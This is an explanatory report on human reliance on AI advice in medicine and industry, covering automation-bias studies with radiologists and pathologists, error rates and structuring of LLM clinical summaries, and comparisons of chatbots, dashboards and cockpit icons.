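AI advice can mislead an expert even without a persuasive written explanation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) in standard categories of cancer risk. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

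| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms. Experiments on answer length have shown that long explanations can raise readers' confidence, but over-reliance also occurs without them.

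Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, so part of the drop may come from correct suggestions raising the figures in the first column, rather than wrong ones lowering those in the second. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Radiologists might look harder when making a real diagnosis, but a system that was nearly always right could make them less watchful.

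Experience protected readers much better in a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk as a percentage and a short interpretation. Each resident saw suitable estimates for some cases and misleading estimates for others.

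Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was misleading. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of cases with suitable estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones.

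The senior residents may have had an easier task than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the suitable ones, and the reports described the findings in words. A resident who knew what those words implied could see that the estimate did not fit. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has to decide what it shows before judging the suggestion.

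The junior residents had some doubts about the misleading estimates. Their median confidence was 3 out of 5 for misleading estimates and 4 for suitable ones, while senior residents' was 1 and 5. Many junior residents apparently sensed that something was wrong but did not know enough to act on it. With only ten residents in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

### What a ten-second limit did to pathologists

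Time pressure might make experts follow wrong advice more often, or follow it further when they do. Rosbach and colleagues looked for both effects in 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated it again with help from an AI system. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

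The AI was a working system, not a simulation. It displayed a percentage, a view of the cells it had detected and some example images, but no written explanation. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the participant saw an incorrect AI estimate.

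| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average weight of AI advice, all cases | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not change how often participants crossed the threshold in the wrong direction, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to greater reliance on the AI, since participants gave its advice more weight when time was short.

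The increase in the weight given to the AI's estimate was probably not due to chance, but it was small. If a participant's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, raising the weight from 0.48 to 0.54 would move the final estimate by only 1.2 points. On its own, that could not explain errors that were 8.4 points larger. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in error is about −4 to +21 points, so the difference merits further study but is not an established effect.

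The 7% figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. In 17 of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, or 2%, physicians gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. But physicians had a right answer to give up and the AI was wrong in only 48 decisions, and they gave it up in 35% of those. A hospital that wants to know what will happen when its software fails needs a figure like the 35%.

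Some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI. Someone who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Participants also crossed to the correct side of the threshold in 29 cases when the AI was right, and their average error across all images was smaller with AI than without it.

The weight participants gave to the AI's advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. Participants who were more confident in their final, AI-assisted estimates tended to have relied on the AI more, so a pathologist's confidence in an estimate is poor evidence that they reached it independently.

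A countdown is closer to the time pressure on a dispatcher or pilot who must act within seconds than to that of a busy clinic, where a pathologist can hurry through an easy case to spend longer on a hard one. But participants only had to estimate a percentage, and the study did not test whether hurried people follow written instructions in the same way.

### A trial that found no trace of AI text in physicians' notes

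Evidence from real clinics seems more reassuring. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, ran a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a medical history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. For the other patients, the report the specialist received gave only age and sex.

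Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the AI reports. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not. The researchers compared 576 clinical notes from patients who had used the chatbot with 300 from patients who had not, to find out whether specialists were simply adopting the AI's assessments. They trained a separate AI model, a *classifier*, on two-thirds of the notes and tested whether it could identify which group each remaining note came from.

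They scored the classifier with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of chatbot patients' notes that the classifier identified correctly, FP is the number of other notes that it wrongly assigned to the chatbot group, and FN is the number of chatbot patients' notes that it missed. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.57, the same as the expected score from tossing a coin for each note with this mix of notes, so it had found no usable difference between the two groups.

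The classifier would probably have detected a widespread change in what specialists wrote, such as many of them copying the AI's phrasing or starting to include details they normally left out. But the trial showed each report on the patient's phone to prevent direct copying, so the result provides little evidence about software that places AI text beside an editable note.

The test could not reliably detect a specialist who accepted the AI's diagnosis and recorded it in their own words. It also would not reveal occasional errors. If the reports had misled specialists about one patient in 50, only about 12 of the 576 notes would have been affected, too few to make the groups look different. The researchers also compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes and found no clear differences. But the number of diagnoses would have stayed the same if a specialist had replaced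 a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

Other results suggest the reports did influence some decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for making decisions, and 63 of those named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. The AI's diagnosis matched the specialist's in 66.7% of the notes examined. In most of the remaining notes, the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. Where both had given one, they agreed in more than 90% of cases.

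Such close agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that specialists anchored on its suggestions, or both. The trial can't separate these explanations because Tao and colleagues did not plant errors in the reports or independently establish each patient's true diagnosis. A future trial could have every patient talk to the chatbot but show the report to only half of the specialists. If specialists who never saw the reports agreed with them just as often, anchoring would be an unlikely explanation.

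## What summaries lose and how to structure them

Summaries save time by leaving things out, so a shorter summary is faster to read but more likely to omit a fact that turns out to matter.

Suppose a patient's record contains ten facts that could each change the treatment, and an LLM includes each one in its summary 95% of the time. If the omissions are independent, about 60% of summaries (0.95^10) will contain all ten facts. At 99% per fact, the share rises to about 90%. A tight word limit lowers it again, because the summary has room for fewer facts.

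A clinician without a summary would also miss some of what is in the record. *Prospects for AI clinical summarization to reduce the burden* (Lee, Vogt and Kumar, 2024) cites a survey in which US physicians spent just over five minutes per visit reviewing records. It also describes a study in which a thorough review took up to 30 minutes, and a second review still led to corrections in 36.6% of cases. An AI summary is therefore best compared with what a hurried reader would find in the chart.

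### Four ways a summary can mislead

Suppose a hospital record contains this note:

> A 71-year-old woman fell and hit her head. She takes warfarin, which thins the blood. A head scan at 14:00 showed no bleeding. The main concern is late bleeding, so repeat the scan at 20:00.

An LLM summarizes it like this:

> Normal head scan at 16:00 in a 71-year-old woman who became dizzy, fell and hit her head. Repeat scan at 20:00 for late bleeding.

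| Flaw | In the summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out fact | No mention of warfarin | She takes warfarin |
| Unsupported addition | She became dizzy | No cause given for the fall |
| Inaccuracy | First scan at 16:00 | First scan at 14:00 |
| Misleading emphasis | Opens with the normal scan | Main concern is late bleeding |

A nurse who doesn't know about the warfarin may put a new headache down to the bump. The dizziness could prompt heart tests that the patient does not need. A doctor who thinks the first scan was at 16:00 may decide that 20:00 is too soon for another. A busy reader may see "normal head scan" and read no further.

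Anyone with the record can check whether a summary omits warfarin or gives a wrong time. Emphasis is harder to judge, because a summary can mislead even when every word is true. The error rates below do not include misleading emphasis.

### How often AI summaries contain errors

Kornblith and colleagues (2025) published error rates for AI summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote 33% of its summaries without any error, compared with 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 added unsupported information in 42% of its summaries, left out relevant facts in 47% and stated something inaccurately in 10%. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

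Most of the errors were not dangerous. On a scale of potential harm up to 7, they averaged 0.57, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. Additions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the present illness. A reader with little time might therefore check the plan for invented details and the examination for omissions.

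In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors sentence by sentence. GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 mock primary care consultations in 18 ways, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

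| Measure | Unsupported additions | Left-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an unsupported addition was more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 77% of all major errors. A hospital that screened these notes only for invented statements would have missed most of the major errors.

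The doctors classed 30% of the additions as "negations", in which the note contradicted what someone had said. These mostly appeared in the plan.

The 1.47% rate is a share of sentences, while Kornblith and colleagues' 42% is a share of summaries. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an addition, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, and a vendor can make the same product look safe or dangerous by choosing whether to count sentences or summaries.

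A tool already used in hospitals had a higher rate per claim. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Bodanki and colleagues examined Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' records, at a seven-hospital health system. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into single claims and checked the record for support. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as unsupported, or about seven per summary.

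The detector adds uncertainty. It agreed with physicians on 97% of claims, but that test covered only five summaries. The true error rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm, or nearer 15% if every one was a missed error. The task was also harder than Asgari and colleagues' because the tool had to summarize a hospital record rather than a single conversation.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because clinical notes repeat each other so much that software could skip many of them without losing information. But if a skipped note contains the only mention of an allergy, the summary will omit the allergy, and the reader won't be able to tell from the text which notes were skipped.

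The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning. Two physicians discussing the same patient could therefore have read summaries that differ in meaning.

People who use these tools also worry about omitted facts. In a pilot of 384 discharges, physicians used AI text in 57% of their final notes, and epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes missing details as the main remaining concern. TechTarget reports that the researchers considered the high omission rate the tool's biggest hurdle. Senior British doctors raised the same concern in February 2026 about software on trial at a London hospital trust, according to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026).

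### When doctors preferred the AI summary

The best evidence that AI summaries can be better than clinicians' own comes from an Imperial College London study of 1,294 real hospital stays. The reviewers were 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries. For half the stays, they saw a summary by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and for the other half, they saw the summary a clinician had written at the time. They did not know which were which.

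The doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. If the reviews are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 18 to 26 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and found fewer potentially harmful errors and gaps in them, though some contained incorrect information.

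Those results strongly support using AI drafts, because the clinicians' summaries came from ordinary work and their flaws had presumably reached patients' family doctors. But approval of a summary does not show whether a family doctor who relied on it would give the right treatment. The Imperial team has yet to test how useful family doctors find the summaries. Approval also does not show how carefully a tired doctor would review the draft at the end of a shift, when physicians often miss errors.

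A reviewer also can't find a fact that nobody wrote down. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., 2026), a smaller Imperial study, tested GPT-4 summaries for nine patients. For three of them, reviewers said they would have had to ask the treating team for information missing from the notes. Hospital staff rarely record that they have completed a task and often don't record advice that a specialist gave by telephone, so the model has to guess what still needs doing. The paper cites research in which 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the hospital record.

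In the first round of the same study, reviewers could only say whether they would sign a summary, and they said yes to 53%. The team then improved the instructions to the model, removed less useful notes from its input and gave reviewers a third answer, "yes, with minor changes". Total approval rose to 82%, but approval without changes rose only from 53% to 54%. Some of the summaries that reviewers had to reject in the first round might have earned the new answer, so the rise is weak evidence that the summaries improved. The 92% and 70% in the larger study also include summaries that needed minor changes.

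Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays, with 22 senior physicians as blinded reviewers. It found similar overall quality, according to Golchini and colleagues. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents there edited a smaller share of AI summaries than of physicians' own, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began with AI.

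The Dutch hospital study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* shows the cost of brevity most directly. Eight blinded clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries from 1 to 5 on each quality:

| Measure | AI summary | Physician's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Completeness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total score out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
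| Both reviewers trusted it | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The AI summaries scored higher on conciseness and lower on completeness by the same amount, so the total scores were equal. Yet reviewers were less willing to trust the AI summaries. The total gives conciseness and completeness equal weight, but omitting a treatment plan can do far more harm than a wordy sentence that takes a few extra seconds to read.

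### A long summary, rewritten

Better structure might let a reader act quickly without losing so much. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department on 9 March, and an LLM summarizes his record in 146 words:

> Mr Reed is a 68-year-old retired electrician with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, gout and arthritis of the knee who arrives with breathlessness that began this morning. The diabetes clinic has followed him since 2014, his diabetes is well controlled, and he had an eye check in November. In 2024 he had a blood clot in his left leg and began taking apixaban, a blood thinner. He stopped apixaban on 3 March before a colonoscopy on 5 March, which found two small polyps. He lives with his wife, manages without help and quit smoking in 2001. In 2023 his throat swelled after an injection of contrast dye for a scan, and he needed adrenaline. Paracetamol controls his knee pain. Blood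 tests in January showed moderately reduced kidney function. His blood pressure is stable on amlodipine, and his last attack of gout was two years ago.

Every statement here is correct, but the order is poor. A man with a previous clot who has stopped his blood thinner and is suddenly breathless may have a clot in his lungs. The usual scan for that requires contrast dye, which could close his throat. A physician reading 240 words a minute would first read about his eyes, his polyps and his wife, and would finish the sentence about the dye after 29 seconds.

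A structured version could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Danger | Severe reaction to contrast dye in 2023 (throat swelled, needed adrenaline). |
| One line | Man of 68 with a leg clot in 2024 who stopped his blood thinner on 3 March, breathless since this morning. |
| Critical for any complaint | Type 2 diabetes. High blood pressure. Moderately reduced kidney function in January. |
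| For breathlessness | Took apixaban for the clot and stopped it for a colonoscopy on 5 March. Gave up smoking in 2001. |
| Fixed fields | Apixaban restarted: not recorded. Other drug allergies: not recorded. Kidney function today: not recorded. |
| Open for detail | Colonoscopy result, diabetes clinic, eye check, gout, knee pain, other medicines, home life. |

This version has about 90 words, excluding the labels. A physician who reads only the first two rows learns about both the likely clot and the danger of the scan in eight seconds, from 32 words. The structured version also highlights, as the long one did not, that nobody has recorded whether Mr Reed restarted apixaban.

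### Putting the danger first

Readers who may have to stop reading at any moment benefit most from a summary that opens with the danger. In the study of emergency one-liners, one reviewer preferred the physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs and "would prompt me to see the patient sooner".

The software may put the wrong danger in the opening line. Readers are most likely to anchor on that line, so a mistake there could do more harm than the same mistake further down. If the line is always filled, trivial warnings may lead readers to skip it.

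Opening a summary with a fact, such as a past reaction to contrast dye, is safer than opening with an instruction, such as "Order a lung scan". A clinician can find the reaction in the record, and it leaves the decision open. The instruction would save the physician a step, but Kornblith et al. and Asgari et al. both found unsupported additions most often in the plan. A summary that led with the plan would put its least reliable part where people read first.

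### One line

A one-line summary requires the LLM to classify the case, and gives a physician something to say to a colleague. It also requires severe compression. In the study by Golchini and colleagues, the notes for each patient averaged 5,598 words.

The LLM's one-sentence summaries scored 3.69 out of 5 for completeness, lower than for accuracy or usefulness. Physicians' own summaries scored 3.25, so people also struggle to summarize a patient's case in one sentence. One reviewer complained that two summaries of the same patient each lacked something useful that the other had. One of them left out that the patient was not taking a blood thinner for a known clot.

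The model's sentences were no more complete when it was given longer notes overall, and they were slightly less complete when the daily progress notes were long. Choosing better notes may help more than supplying more of them. Sentences scored somewhat higher when the model had chosen to read an available imaging report, although this difference could be due to chance.

Compression can also create errors. An LLM might change "stopped his blood thinner on 3 March" to "off his blood thinner since 3 March". The second phrase means that Mr Reed has not restarted the drug, but the record leaves open whether he did so after the colonoscopy. A one-line summary therefore works better as the opening of a fuller summary than as a replacement for it.

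### A critical part and a part for the complaint

Some facts about a patient matter whatever the complaint, while others matter only for certain complaints. A patient's past smoking, for example, is relevant to breathlessness but not to a sprained wrist. Emergency physicians asked for summaries that fitted their work, and *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a resulting system that separates these two kinds of facts.

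The physician enters a complaint, such as chest pain. The software finds the five sections of the record closest in meaning to the complaint and passes them to a small LLM, which writes a list of three critical findings, then a paragraph about the complaint. This takes under 30 seconds on two small computers with no internet connection, so it could run in an ambulance or a rural clinic.

The critical findings are supposed to matter for any complaint, but the LLM receives only the five sections that the software chose for the current one. A search for "breathlessness" might not return a 2023 radiology note about a reaction to contrast dye, and then the reaction could not appear in either part of the summary. A safer design would fill the critical part from a separate search for allergies, blood thinners and other standing dangers, whatever the complaint.

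The complaint can be wrong. Golchini and colleagues gave their LLM the complaint that a triage nurse had entered. In 12 of 111 completed reviews (11%), the nurse's entry did not match the complaint in the physician's one-liner, and the researchers excluded those cases. In an emergency department, a summary built around the nurse's entry would sometimes focus on the wrong problem. The summary's critical part gives some protection, as long as it does not also depend on the complaint.

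The system's developers used another AI model to judge its summaries. The judge marked each claim as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not found in it. The accuracy score is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁ × (supported ÷ all claims) + w₂ × (contradicted ÷ all claims) + w₃ × (not found ÷ all claims)

The accuracy formula penalizes contradicted claims heavily and treats unsupported claims as neutral. It scores only what the summary contains, so omissions don't lower the score, and a summary that said only "Mr Reed is 68" would score perfectly. The developers therefore rated completeness separately, and a buyer who is shown only an accuracy score should ask for the completeness score too. Ratings by an AI judge also can't show whether physicians would decide faster or better with a two-part summary than with a single paragraph.

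### Fields that show what is missing

When a summary written as a paragraph omits an allergy, nothing shows the reader that it is missing. A fixed field for allergies needs an entry even when the information is absent, so the reader can see the gap and ask the patient.

This works only if the software distinguishes between "none", meaning that someone asked and the patient has no allergies, and "not recorded", meaning that nobody knows. MDedge quotes Wael Salloum of the AI company Mendel, who said in 2024 that his team had seen summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had them. A wrong entry like this is worse than an empty field because it makes clinicians less likely to ask about allergies.

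"Not recorded" can also be wrong. If software has read only 12 of a patient's 200 notes, the information may be in the other 188. "Not found in 12 of 200 notes" would be longer but more accurate, and it would help the reader decide whether to search further.

Asgari and colleagues report the strongest results for structured notes, although these results do not show that the fields caused the improvement. In one series of tests, GPT-4 had to sort each consultation into set fields. Between the first version and the last, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 across 25 notes, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and unsupported additions from 4 to 3.

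The first version had fixed fields and an instruction to write "not mentioned" where the transcript gave no answer, but it still left out 61 major facts. Later versions added rules requiring the model to state whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negative findings such as the absence of fever, keep all quantities, and list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose. The last version also allowed only four headings. The improvement probably came from telling the model exactly what to include, so a designer who copies only the fixed fields may get little benefit.

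In a second pair of tests, a prompt with a more detailed template and similar rules also reduced major errors. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and major additions fell from 4 to 1.

More structure can also make a summary worse. When the researchers had GPT-4 break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, it made 25 major additions and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 with the simpler of those two templates. Perhaps the facts lost their context when the model separated them, or mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

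The researchers revised their instructions and tested them on the same small set of consultations, so the final figures probably overstate how well the method works. Even without that bias, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11% of notes. Asgari and colleagues all work for Tortus AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. A hospital should repeat the test on its own patients before relying on a similar template.

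### Length limits and detail on request

A length limit keeps a summary readable, but an LLM may meet it by leaving out information the reader needs. Lee and colleagues describe a test in which several AI models shortened neuroradiology case reports to less than a fifth of their length. The models often dropped critical information from the end of the report, typically the treatment or the patient's outcome.

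*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected physicians' feedback on 208 AI summaries of real records. The physicians rated 75 of the summaries negatively, and their comments included both "too long" and "missing information". Both complaints can apply to the same summary, as they would have to Mr Reed's first one if it had kept the eye check and dropped the contrast dye.

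A limit on each part therefore makes more sense than a limit on the whole summary. The software might allow up to 25 words in the one-line part and three items in the critical part, but set no limit on the allergy field, because nobody should shorten a list of allergies to save space. A cap of three critical items is still risky for a patient with five serious conditions, so the software could show "2 more" to make clear that the list is incomplete.

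Showing details only when the reader asks for them lets the designer keep the top of the summary short without deleting anything. In the rewritten example, the physician can ignore the colonoscopy unless it becomes relevant, for instance if the team wants to restart a blood thinner soon after a polyp was removed. But a hidden fact helps only people who open it, and someone who doesn't suspect bleeding has no reason to look under "colonoscopy result".

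The labels can reduce this risk. "Colonoscopy, 5 March: two polyps" gives the reader more information than "colonoscopy result" and adds only a few words. Hospitals could also record which sections people open. If physicians often open the same one for a certain complaint, its contents probably belong in the visible part.

### Structured handover notes

Structured summaries suit handover because the outgoing team knows the patient and the incoming team needs the main facts quickly. Hartman and colleagues trained an LLM to write structured notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. According to *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians*, the LLM's notes were slightly less useful than physicians' own, with minor omissions and less polished wording but no major safety problems. Both kinds of note were for real patients,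 but the comparison covered the quality of the notes, not what the ward team did with them.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) has gone further towards routine use. In a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit, its software collects the relevant notes before each shift change, writes a summary in a standard format and sends it to the incoming physicians by email or chat. DIHI (2026) reports that the team validated the system on 8,924 summaries. That is a large sample for judging the text, but it can't show whether the standard format prevents mistakes that a summary written as a paragraph would not.

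To find out, researchers could give incoming teams the same facts in either form, leave a few deliberate gaps, and record how quickly each team acted and what it missed. The same experiment would suit a control room or a dispatch centre, where none of the choices described here has been tested. Some would need adapting, since an operator taking over a chemical plant has no "complaint" to organize a summary around. But a fixed field that reads "Relief valve 3 reopened after maintenance: not recorded" could prompt a check before the outgoing shift goes home.

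## When graphics, icons or speech serve better than paragraphs

A pilot landing an aircraft has little attention to spare for reading even the best-organised summary on a cockpit screen. The pilot is watching the runway and the instruments, has both hands on the controls, and may hear a new instruction over the radio at any moment.

People read prose one statement at a time. Suppose a control-room operator wants to know which of six pumps is overheating, and an LLM answers with a paragraph that gives each pump's temperature over the past hour. The operator has to read to the end, remember the figures and compare them. On a graph with six lines, the line climbing away from the rest stands out almost at once. The graph also stays in view, so the operator can answer the telephone and return to it without searching for the right sentence.

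The graph is little help, however, if the operator asks why pump 3 is overheating. A sentence such as "Someone closed its cooling valve at 13:40 for maintenance" is a better answer and would be hard to show in a graphic.

Vessey's 1991 theory of *cognitive fit* generalises this. People solve problems better when the form of the information matches what the task requires them to do with it. Otherwise, they have to convert it first, for example by turning a paragraph of numbers into a mental picture of a trend, which takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

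### A chatbot against a dashboard

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, ran an online experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager used either a chatbot built on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters, both drawing on the same invented factory data. The managers did three tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption. After each task, they completed a NASA workload questionnaire, which covers factors including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

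| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The accuracy figures are average scores as a share of the maximum. The chatbot was 37 seconds faster on the easy task, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The dashboard was faster on the other two tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. The chatbot's higher accuracy on the easy task is also uncertain. The main analysis puts the advantage at 2 to 13 percentage points, but a further analysis by the same researchers found no reliable difference in accuracy on any task.

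Managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot throughout, but the gap shrank from 1.74 on the easy task to 0.78 on the hard one, on the statistical model's scale. The gap on the hard task was still clearly above zero, although the paper's discussion describes it as having disappeared. On that task, managers who used the chatbot felt they had worked less, but they were no faster and no more accurate. A hospital or plant that judged such a tool by how easy its staff found the work could overrate it.

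All the managers did the tasks in the same order, so those with the dashboard had more practice by the time they reached the hard one. This could explain part of the narrowing, because a dashboard takes longer to learn. But an older experiment by Speier and Morris, which the researchers cite, also found that a text-based tool gave more accurate results on simple tasks, while a visual tool was more accurate on complex ones. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the hard task than GPT-4o did, but it would still present its findings one sentence at a time.

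Managers who rated their own data skills as low scored about 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard, while other managers did about equally well with either. The planned comparison between the most and least skilled groups did not confirm this pattern, so the pattern is only a hint that a chatbot might help people who struggle with charts.

### When a quick answer raises doubt

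An earlier study by the same team, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the mixed result. In it, 20 people, 18 with a computer science background, used both a chatbot and a commercial factory dashboard. With each, they looked up one fact and solved one problem, such as choosing a sequence of machines for an urgent order. The researchers then interviewed them.

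The chatbot was faster than the dashboard on two of the four tasks and more accurate on one, with no clear difference on the others. In the interviews, participants said the chatbot saved them from having to find the right view, remember values while switching screens and compare the values themselves. Some got lost in the dashboard, including one who zoomed in on a machine and could not work out how to go back.

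But the chatbot's answers did not show the data behind them, so participants who doubted an answer had to find another way to check it. Some asked the same question again to see if the answer changed. Others challenged the answer and lost confidence when the chatbot revised it. Asking again is a weak check because a model may make the same error with the data twice. With a dashboard, users could look at the values directly.

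The participants' preferences followed the same division. When speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot, three the dashboard and two both. When they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. The sample was small and mostly students, but the managers in the larger experiment gave a similar answer. Although they had found the chatbot less demanding, they were no more willing to act on its information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool.

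A chatbot that displayed the relevant chart beside its answer would let users check the answer at a glance. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, but neither of their studies tested the combination. Their tasks also involved managing a factory, where a wrong answer costs money, rather than controlling a process that could injure someone within minutes.

Some participants in the smaller study found an overview more useful when they did not yet know what to ask, and the chatbot more useful once they had a specific question. This division would suit a control room, where operators facing an unexpected alarm may well not know what to ask. An LLM that only responds to questions can't help an operator who hasn't noticed that a second pump is failing, but a display of all six pumps might.

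### Air traffic instructions as sound, text and icons

Pilots receive most instructions from air traffic control by radio. They repeat each one back, a step called a *readback*, so the controller can catch mistakes. Large aircraft can also receive text messages from controllers, but only for instructions that are not urgent.

In *ATCion*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with pilots and a controller to design icons for these instructions. Each message appears as a small panel. An icon on the left shows the action, such as landing or turning left. The right side shows details such as the runway number, with the name of the action written beneath them. The icon for "hold short", an order to stop before a runway, includes dashed lines like those pilots see on the ground.

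Twelve pilots then flew approaches and landings in a virtual-reality simulator under three conditions. In one they only heard the instructions, in another they also saw them as text, and in the third they also saw the icon panel. The text or icons appeared two seconds after the sound began and stayed on the screen until the next instruction. A message with more than four terms counted as long.

| Measure | Sound only | Sound and text | Sound and icons |
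|---|---|---|---|
| Average task load (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 2.88 | 2.50 |
| Readback delay | 1.02 seconds | 1.44 seconds | 1.10 seconds |
| Delay, short messages | 0.88 seconds | 1.20 seconds | 1.12 seconds |
| Delay, long messages | 1.64 seconds | 2.45 seconds | 1.00 second |
| Readback accuracy | 78.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy, short messages | 85.4% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy, long messages | 48.9% | 77.5% | 78.6% |

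After only hearing a long message, pilots correctly repeated about half of its key terms. On-screen text raised that share by nearly 29 percentage points, and using icons instead of text added one more point. So for long messages, nearly all the benefit came from having something to look back at, whether text or icons. For short messages, text did not change accuracy, and icons raised it by about four points.

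The overall gain in accuracy from icons over sound alone was probably not due to chance. The other differences are less certain. Delays did not differ clearly between the conditions. For task load, the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers reported no significance test. Each pilot heard only one long message per condition, so each figure in the bottom row is based on 12 readbacks. Most pilots preferred the icons to text, but that difference could be due to chance.

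Besides using pictures, the icon panel split each instruction into parts and put each part in a fixed place. One pilot said that being "broken into chunks" made it less overwhelming. Text in the same layout might have worked as well. The panel's order caused trouble for another pilot, because it did not always match the order in which controllers speak.

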